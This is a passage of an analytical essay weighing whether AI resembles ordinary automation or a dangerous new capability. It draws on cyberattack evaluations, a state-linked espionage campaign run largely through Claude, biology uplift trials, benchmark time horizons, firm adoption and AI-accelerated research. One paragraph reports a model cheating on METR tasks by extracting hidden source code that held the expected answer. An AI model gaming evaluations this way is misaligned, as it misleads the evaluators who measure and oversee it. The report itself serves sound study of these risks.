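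Validating AI task by task slows down a hospital or a bank but hardly affects the developer of a general model, who releases it with no particular task in mind. A company that runs a public chatbot is a deployer as well as a developer, so it would at least be liable for what the chatbot does. A developer who publishes a model's weights can leave both the checking and the liability to millions of strangers. People who compare AI with office software are most confident about release when the weights are published, even though there may then be no responsible firm left to do the validating.

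Process automation is a precedent for leaving AI development unrestricted. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, finds no international agreement that has restricted it, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. She doesn't find this reassuring, because governments have a poor record of controlling information technologies and she expects advanced AI to bring new harms. The record is poor partly because the harms are hard to see. Controls may therefore be absent more because they were hard to agree on than because they weren't needed.

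### Scale and correlated failure

Critics of the comparison object that "just software" understates the danger of one flaw in a widely shared model. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise this danger. A bad loan officer harms only one branch's customers, while a flawed lending model can harm customers at every bank that uses it.

Defenders of the automation view reply that software has always had this problem. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's program, disabled a good part of the internet. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that his investment bank cut itself off from the internet for a week in January 2003 because of the SQL Slammer worm. Slammer had reached most of the world's vulnerable computers within about ten minutes. MalwareTech (2026), who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, says in *Machine Speed is a lie* that self-spreading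 attacks have long been normal and that defending against even the fastest doesn't require AI. Microsoft had released the relevant patches six months before Slammer and two months before WannaCry. Sinofsky held in August 2026 that AI changes the speed and scale of computer security but not the nature of the problem.

The reply shows that correlated failure is not new. It is less convincing as evidence that existing arrangements handle it, since both worms spread through computers whose owners had not installed a free patch. Speed also matters more than Sinofsky's phrase suggests. If attackers need days instead of months to exploit a published flaw, an organisation that takes six weeks to install updates loses protection it used to have, even though the flaw is of a familiar kind.

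Errors of judgement are harder to notice than a worm that crashes computers. If a model slightly underrates one group of job applicants, no single decision looks wrong. Buying from several suppliers may help less than it does with ordinary software, because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An applicant wrongly rejected by one company's model is therefore more likely to be wrongly rejected by the next company's model too, and neither employer could see the pattern from its own decisions alone.

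## Whether AI adds new capabilities or makes existing ones cheaper

The automation comparison works best if AI mainly makes existing work cheaper, because legislators have already written rules for most of that work. Those who compare AI to nuclear weapons fear that it will let people cause harm they could not cause before. Those who see AI as a general-purpose technology also expect new abilities, but they think most will come slowly, as firms and individuals invent uses for it.

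An ability can be new to the world or only new to the people who have just acquired it. The ability to set off a nuclear explosion was new to the world in 1945 but new only to the Soviet Union in 1949, and the NPT exists to stop an ability that some states already have from reaching others. A fall in cost can be enough to spread an ability. The United States had enriched uranium by other methods during the Second World War, but the gas centrifuge made it possible to do so in a smaller plant that used far less electricity, and Pakistan built its bomb with it. So even if AI only makes an existing ability cheaper, that does not settle the argument in favour of the automation comparison, because it also matters how much cheaper the ability becomes, and for whom.

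### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk, or how much open-weight models add to existing dangers. One of their two worked examples is the making of fake sexual images of real people:

1. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
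2. The analyst describes the existing risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older software.
3. The analyst lists the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. The analyst looks for evidence of what the new models add. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no editing skill can then use the adapted version.
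5. The analyst considers how easily society could defend itself. Many of these models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically withhold them, but platforms could crack down on versions adapted for this purpose.
6. The analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance that people will go on misusing models that are already public, whatever safeguards later ones have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models had added considerable risk, even though people could already make such images. Dynamite is an older example. Gunpowder could already destroy a building, but dynamite was more powerful, and a wave of terrorism followed its invention. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this terrorism helped expand the FBI's surveillance.

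The other worked example is the automated search for software flaws, where Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. Attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, which had come to help defenders more than attackers. They assumed that defenders would keep this advantage and that better models would not change the balance dramatically.

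They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though being incomplete does not make them wrong.

The method doesn't compare the risk of publishing a model with the benefits, so it isn't enough to determine whether a company should release one. It also covers only threats that somebody has already thought of, so it doesn't address Thompson's worry about abilities that surprise even the developers.

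### Cyberattacks

Skilled teams were taking over companies' computer networks long before language models existed, often with free tools. Companies defend themselves by installing updates, limiting what each account can reach and watching for intruders. AI's contribution to such attacks is harder to establish. Some of the best public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

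AISI built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the whole sequence, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a later version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3. In 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier one had failed.

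The simulated network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, models weren't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm, and the exercise began after the attacker had got in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has access to their networks, and that its tests can't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The testers told the model to attack, so the results don't show whether models would exceed their instructions.

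Human experts can already do all of this, but the ability would be new to a criminal who has access to a network and lacks an expert's skill. An unmonitored network is also a fair model of some real targets, such as a small firm with one part-time technician.

The results weaken the assumption behind the low 2024 rating. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The figures are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Defenders have gained as well, and some report large advances in finding flaws in their own systems. Still, the 2024 rating is not evidence about current models unless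 someone redoes the analysis.

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

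Anthropic's account of the campaign fits the automation comparison well, although the company calls the campaign a fundamental shift in how advanced attackers use AI. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and its own development work focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". The model's output also included passwords that did not work and public information labelled as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

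The saving in labour was still large. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. At that ratio, one person could in principle supervise more than 20 operations at once. Anthropic's broader estimate that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort implies a smaller saving, five- to tenfold.

A well-funded state group could presumably have attacked the same targets by hiring more people. The campaign is therefore evidence that AI made spying cheaper for a group that already knew how to do it. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale, which is plausible, but GTG-1002 was already experienced. All the evidence comes from one company's records of its own product. Anthropic could examine those records and ban the accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its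 own computers, the developer would probably have seen nothing.

OpenAI's safety rules distinguish between increasing existing risks and creating new ones. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while one rated "Critical" could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

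The rating is a reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence of a new ability than the general definition suggests. In cybersecurity, a model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Intelligence agencies already find and exploit such flaws with large teams of specialists. A model that did it alone would automate their work and give almost everyone else a new ability.

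### Small gains over many steps

Longer tasks make the distinction even less clear. In a hypothetical 32-step attack, one failure ends the attempt, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the next. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has about a 19% chance of finishing (0.95^32). At 99% per step, the chance is about 72%.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
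|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

The last of these models makes fewer mistakes than the first, but it does nothing that the first can't do. The models would be hard to tell apart in tests of single steps, but someone who ran the whole attack a few times would probably conclude that the last model could do it and the first could not.

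AISI's results roughly fit this pattern. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, which test skills separately, about the same as several rival models, and that the larger difference appeared in the long simulation. In the simple calculation, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 to about 97.6%. Halving the rate of mistakes would therefore be enough to explain the gap between the two models.

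The calculation predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about 22% of its attempts and Mythos Preview about 46%, but they finished 0 of 10 and 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain both shortfalls, but a more likely explanation is that some steps are much harder than others, so a weaker model tends to stop at the same place. A model that gets past such a step has arguably gained an ability, not just become more careful. The calculation also doesn't account for models detecting a mistake and trying again.

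An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 19% chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. This helps only if each attempt is cheap and failures go unnoticed. A company that detects the first failed attempt and closes the gap removes most of the advantage, so monitoring is more useful against such an attacker than the success rate of a single attempt suggests.

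A regulator who waits for a model to complete a dangerous task may therefore get very little warning. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on that measure, but an updated version of its successor finished most of its attempts a few months later. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier signal, because it rises before a model completes any attack.

### Biology

In biology, governments worry most that someone with little training could make a dangerous virus. Much of the necessary information was public before language models existed. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the main obstacles come later, in obtaining materials and equipment and in learning practical skills through lab work. If they are right, a model that answers questions well may add little risk.

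Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. All of them had access to the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

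Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

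Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This makes sense for skills such as keeping a cell culture sterile, which are easier to learn by watching. Models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, errors that novices would have trouble noticing. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

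The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also worked on separate, partly simplified tasks and did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial did not measure how many would complete a whole project.

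The age of the models is a greater problem. Most of the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not turn novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about models released a year later.

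The gains are much larger on computer-based work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on all three kinds of task, which included designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Physical skill may therefore be the main remaining obstacle, and robots could reduce that obstacle. In *ABC-Bench*, a laboratory robot running scripts written by one of OpenAI's smaller models assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

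Anthropic's safety assessments use two thresholds that correspond closely to the two meanings of "new". A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Such weapons already exist, but the ability would be new to that person. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts even a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon.

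In June 2026 Anthropic decided to treat its model Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it said it was difficult to be fully confident. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near the higher threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist produced better plans than every team with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

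In this exercise the model seems to have made up for missing specialist knowledge, not just saved time. But there were only six teams, all of them had the model, the 72.5 days are an estimate, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The model performed less well in other tests. When five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Experts also reported that it was weak at generating original ideas, recovered poorly from its errors and presented over-optimistic plans.

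The rice exercise is consistent with the laboratory trial because the two tested different users and tasks. Hong and colleagues studied whether novices could do physical work with models from 2025, while Anthropic studied whether trained biologists could plan with a model from 2026. Anthropic also distinguishes between users in its assessment of a smaller model, Sonnet 5. It considers the model's help limited for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but is unsure how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise. A rule based only on what novices can do would miss this possible speed-up for experts.

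### The choice of baseline

An estimate of marginal risk depends on what the analyst compares the model with. Anthropic says its concern is harmful help that people could not have got from other sources. Those sources change over time and now include other AI models.

Reflection AI used this reasoning when it published the weights of its first model, Beam, in November 2026. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially worsen the situation relative to comparable open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, but the next best scored 60.7%. Beam came eleventh on a DNA design task.

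If people can already download an equally capable model, stopping Beam would protect hardly anyone. But every developer can make the same argument. A score of 31% on the pathogen test is already better than the median human expert's. If open models had risen from there to 61% one percentage point at a time, 30 developers could each have said truthfully that their release added almost nothing. The scores do not measure success in a laboratory, so the danger may have increased much less than the scores. Even so, comparing each model only with the previous one would hide the total increase.

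Beam's training to refuse harmful requests protects less than similar training would in a model whose weights a company keeps private. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

Analysts could compare a new model with two baselines. Comparing it with the best model already available indicates whether blocking its release would help. Comparing it with what people could do before language models, using search engines and textbooks, indicates how much the danger has grown in total. Governments need the second comparison to decide how much to spend on screening DNA orders or preparing for epidemics, even when the first shows almost no difference.

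### Mathematics, science and software

A new ability should be easier to recognise in mathematics, because a theorem is either already known or not, but people have made mistakes even there. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found existing papers with solutions he had not known about. The search was useful and saved people time, but it produced no new mathematics. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved a different Erdős problem more or less on its own.

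OpenAI made a far larger claim in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the other results might contain errors. The computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had proved it before. If each manuscript took a specialist a week to check, checking all of them would take nearly 14 years of work. Until mathematicians have checked a good part of them, the number of manuscripts is poor evidence of how much new mathematics they contain.

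In experimental science it is also hard to say who made a discovery. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Judging the model's contribution would require knowing what the researchers gave it and how long they would have needed to reach the same result without it. Anthropic has also said that a model trained by Mythos 5, with only high-level human direction, outperformed one recently described in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic had not published the results when it made that claim, so outsiders could not check the comparison.

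The translation of Bun into a new programming language is a much clearer case of automation. Bun, which Anthropic owns, is a program that runs JavaScript software. Its developers used AI to translate it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. They already knew from the old version what the new one had to do, and they could check the result with existing tests. Programmers have translated software between languages for decades, but translating a large program without AI is so slow and tedious that most companies never attempt it.

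Cheap translation could still change what software companies can do about security. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year came from errors in how programs handle memory. Rust prevents most of these errors, and companies have known this for years, but they left their old code in place because rewriting it cost too much. If the price falls far enough, they could remove a large class of flaws that they now fix one at a time. They would have to check the translations carefully, because Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections, and an AI system that copies the old program too closely may do so often.

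## How fast AI capabilities turn into economic effects

The three comparisons imply different timetables. If AI is like electricity, most of its economic effects should take decades, because firms have to reorganise before they gain much. If it is like earlier software, the effects should arrive steadily, as one task after another becomes cheaper to do with a model. People who make the nuclear comparison expect the most important effects to arrive before institutions can respond. So far, AI models have improved exponentially on tests and gained users quickly, while output and employment have changed much less.

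### Performance on tests

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known measure of progress, the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff give AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has roughly this form:

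p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

The horizon is much shorter for a user who needs more reliability. With b equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to four hours and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short. But a firm that can tolerate only one error in a hundred will get far less from a model than one would expect from the headline number.

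GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. The choice of tasks affects shorter horizons too. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. The doubling time also depends on the starting year. In the same update, it was between six and seven months counting from 2019, but 89 days counting from 2024.

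Cheating also makes measured horizons more uncertain. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

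Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds similar growth with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and has risen by an estimated 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. By one rule of thumb, the horizon at 80% reliability doubles with every five points, which would take 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer can mark.

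### Performance at work

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

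These results are well below what the tests would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% reliability on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that convert index scores into METR horizons give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and somebody who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam's comparison is rough, since he adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and OpenAI's staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, these adjustments would have to be very large to close a gap of more than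 thirtyfold.

Agents are weakest where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. But agents are improving at judgement too. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

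Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow product development predicts this gap between tests and work. The gap's existence doesn't show that it will last for decades, because success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Who uses AI, and how much

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. American firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. New technologies often spread faster once early users have worked out what they are good for, so it may happen sooner.

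Older Census figures on AI use are not comparable with newer ones. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Dror Poleg, who charts the series, warns against reading the jump in the figures when the question changed as growth in adoption.

Firms have become good at predicting their own near-term use of AI. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. In 2023, firms had expected much faster growth than they achieved. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the expected share at 20% to 23% between December and May, so firms were not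 planning for a sudden jump.

Surveys of workers show higher AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of firms used AI, but about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Firm size explains some of the difference. For example, if 900 firms have 5 employees each and 17% of them use AI, while 100 firms have 200 employees each and 33% of them use it, then about 19% of all the firms use AI, but those firms employ 30% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds a similar gap in real data, where 18% of firms use AI but the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Another reason for the difference is that some employees use chatbots without their employer's knowledge.

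Most surveys count a person who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user. In World Bank slides drawn from his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan estimated that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He calculated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours. These figures predate the agents that now work for hours at a time, so they probably understate current use, but they still show why a large number of users can produce a small gain.

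### From use to output

Software development has adopted AI faster than most work, so delays in later steps should show up there early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that had set its developers a "2x" target. Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which colleagues normally review. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI came to write about 90% of them. The number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to check.

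The company coped by skipping human review more often. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310, so the number without human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Whether this made the company more productive depends on how many faults the automated reviewers missed. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

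More code doesn't necessarily mean more products that people want. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Coding time was only one limit on the number of useful programs, because someone also has to decide what to build, test it and find customers.

The pattern is similar for profits. In its 2026 survey, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, but this share would not change if firms that already benefited gained more. Competition can also lead firms to pass savings on to customers, so AI could help the economy without raising profits.

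Customers are nonetheless spending far more on AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He thinks customers probably get more value than they pay for, because open models keep prices down. But few firms report higher profits, so some of the spending must be experimental.

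Measuring how much time AI saves has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that many developers now run several agents at once, so timing one task no longer gives a reliable answer. And if time horizons double every 3.6 months, an experiment that takes a year to run and publish describes models with about a tenth of the current time horizon.

### Jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young workers. In the August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. This pattern fits the automation comparison, since firms often give beginners routine tasks that a model can do.

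Remote work is a competing explanation. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners if training them remotely is hard. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

Another researcher, Wu, found no spike in unemployment among graduates. The Stanford gap could still be real, because graduates who fail to get programming jobs may take other work or stay in education, and neither group counts as unemployed. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could still not do any job from 2022 "end-to-end". A firm can hire fewer people even if AI does only part of each job, but Chollet's claim does count against forecasts of sudden mass replacement.

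### The lags of electricity and computing

AI is spreading faster than electric motors did. Motors took nearly forty years to supply half of American factories' power, whereas more than a fifth of American firms used AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But adopting AI can involve a much smaller change than replacing half a factory's steam power, since a firm counts as an AI user if one employee drafts letters with it.

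Computing is a closer match to AI because firms could buy computers without rebuilding their premises. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up strongly until about 1995, and it slowed again about ten years later. If AI took as long as the personal computer, counting from 2022, its main effect on productivity would begin around 2036.

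AI could be quicker because most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, and a model can help them learn to use it. But the delays at the company that He and colleagues studied were mainly about checking and responsibility, and a faster model makes those delays worse unless firms also learn to trust automated checks. The evidence so far suggests that most industries will take years rather than months, but it is too early to say whether that means five years or thirty.

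### Laboratories that automate their own research

The need to reorganise work delays the use of AI much less in an AI laboratory than in a hospital. The laboratory's staff build the tools they use and can often test within days whether a new model is better. If AI speeds up their research, better models arrive sooner and could speed it up further. Supporters of the general-purpose technology comparison can't rule out this feedback by pointing to slow adoption in other industries.

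Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. This estimate was also self-reported, and the private version of the same document called a doubling plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

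METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic making its own assessment. It took no payment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

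It is harder to tell how much of this acceleration came from AI. METR guesses about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident Anthropic had not begun scaling up training compute any faster. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

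Staff at Anthropic who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This can be consistent with an overall doubling, since the whole research process would go about twice as fast if AI made 55% of it 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. A discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa makes a related point: if researchers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and needed both kinds of work in fixed proportion, their output could at most double even if coding took no time. The staff may also be overestimating. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it difficult to judge such gains accurately.

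Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details could help other developers go faster. That risk is real, but withholding the details leaves governments relying on an evaluator that needs Anthropic's permission for access.

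METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

Some people drew far more alarming conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, in 2027. METR's results do not establish that. A laboratory that works twice as fast because of AI will stay at that speed unless each new model adds a further speed-up, and the parts of research that AI can't do may increasingly limit its speed. People at OpenAI attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra mostly to humans, according to the iXBT article. However,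 METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within the next 12 months, although it was not confident about that either.

As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, faster research would not make hospitals or banks reorganise any sooner. But it would leave less time to prepare for attackers. GTG-1002 was already using a model to run most of its spying campaign when fewer than a fifth of American firms used AI at all. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept growing at the rate AISI estimated in February, then by the time an organisation had spent a year replacing a vulnerable system, models could handle attacks about six times as long as when it started.

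## Whether the inputs to AI can be counted and withheld as uranium can

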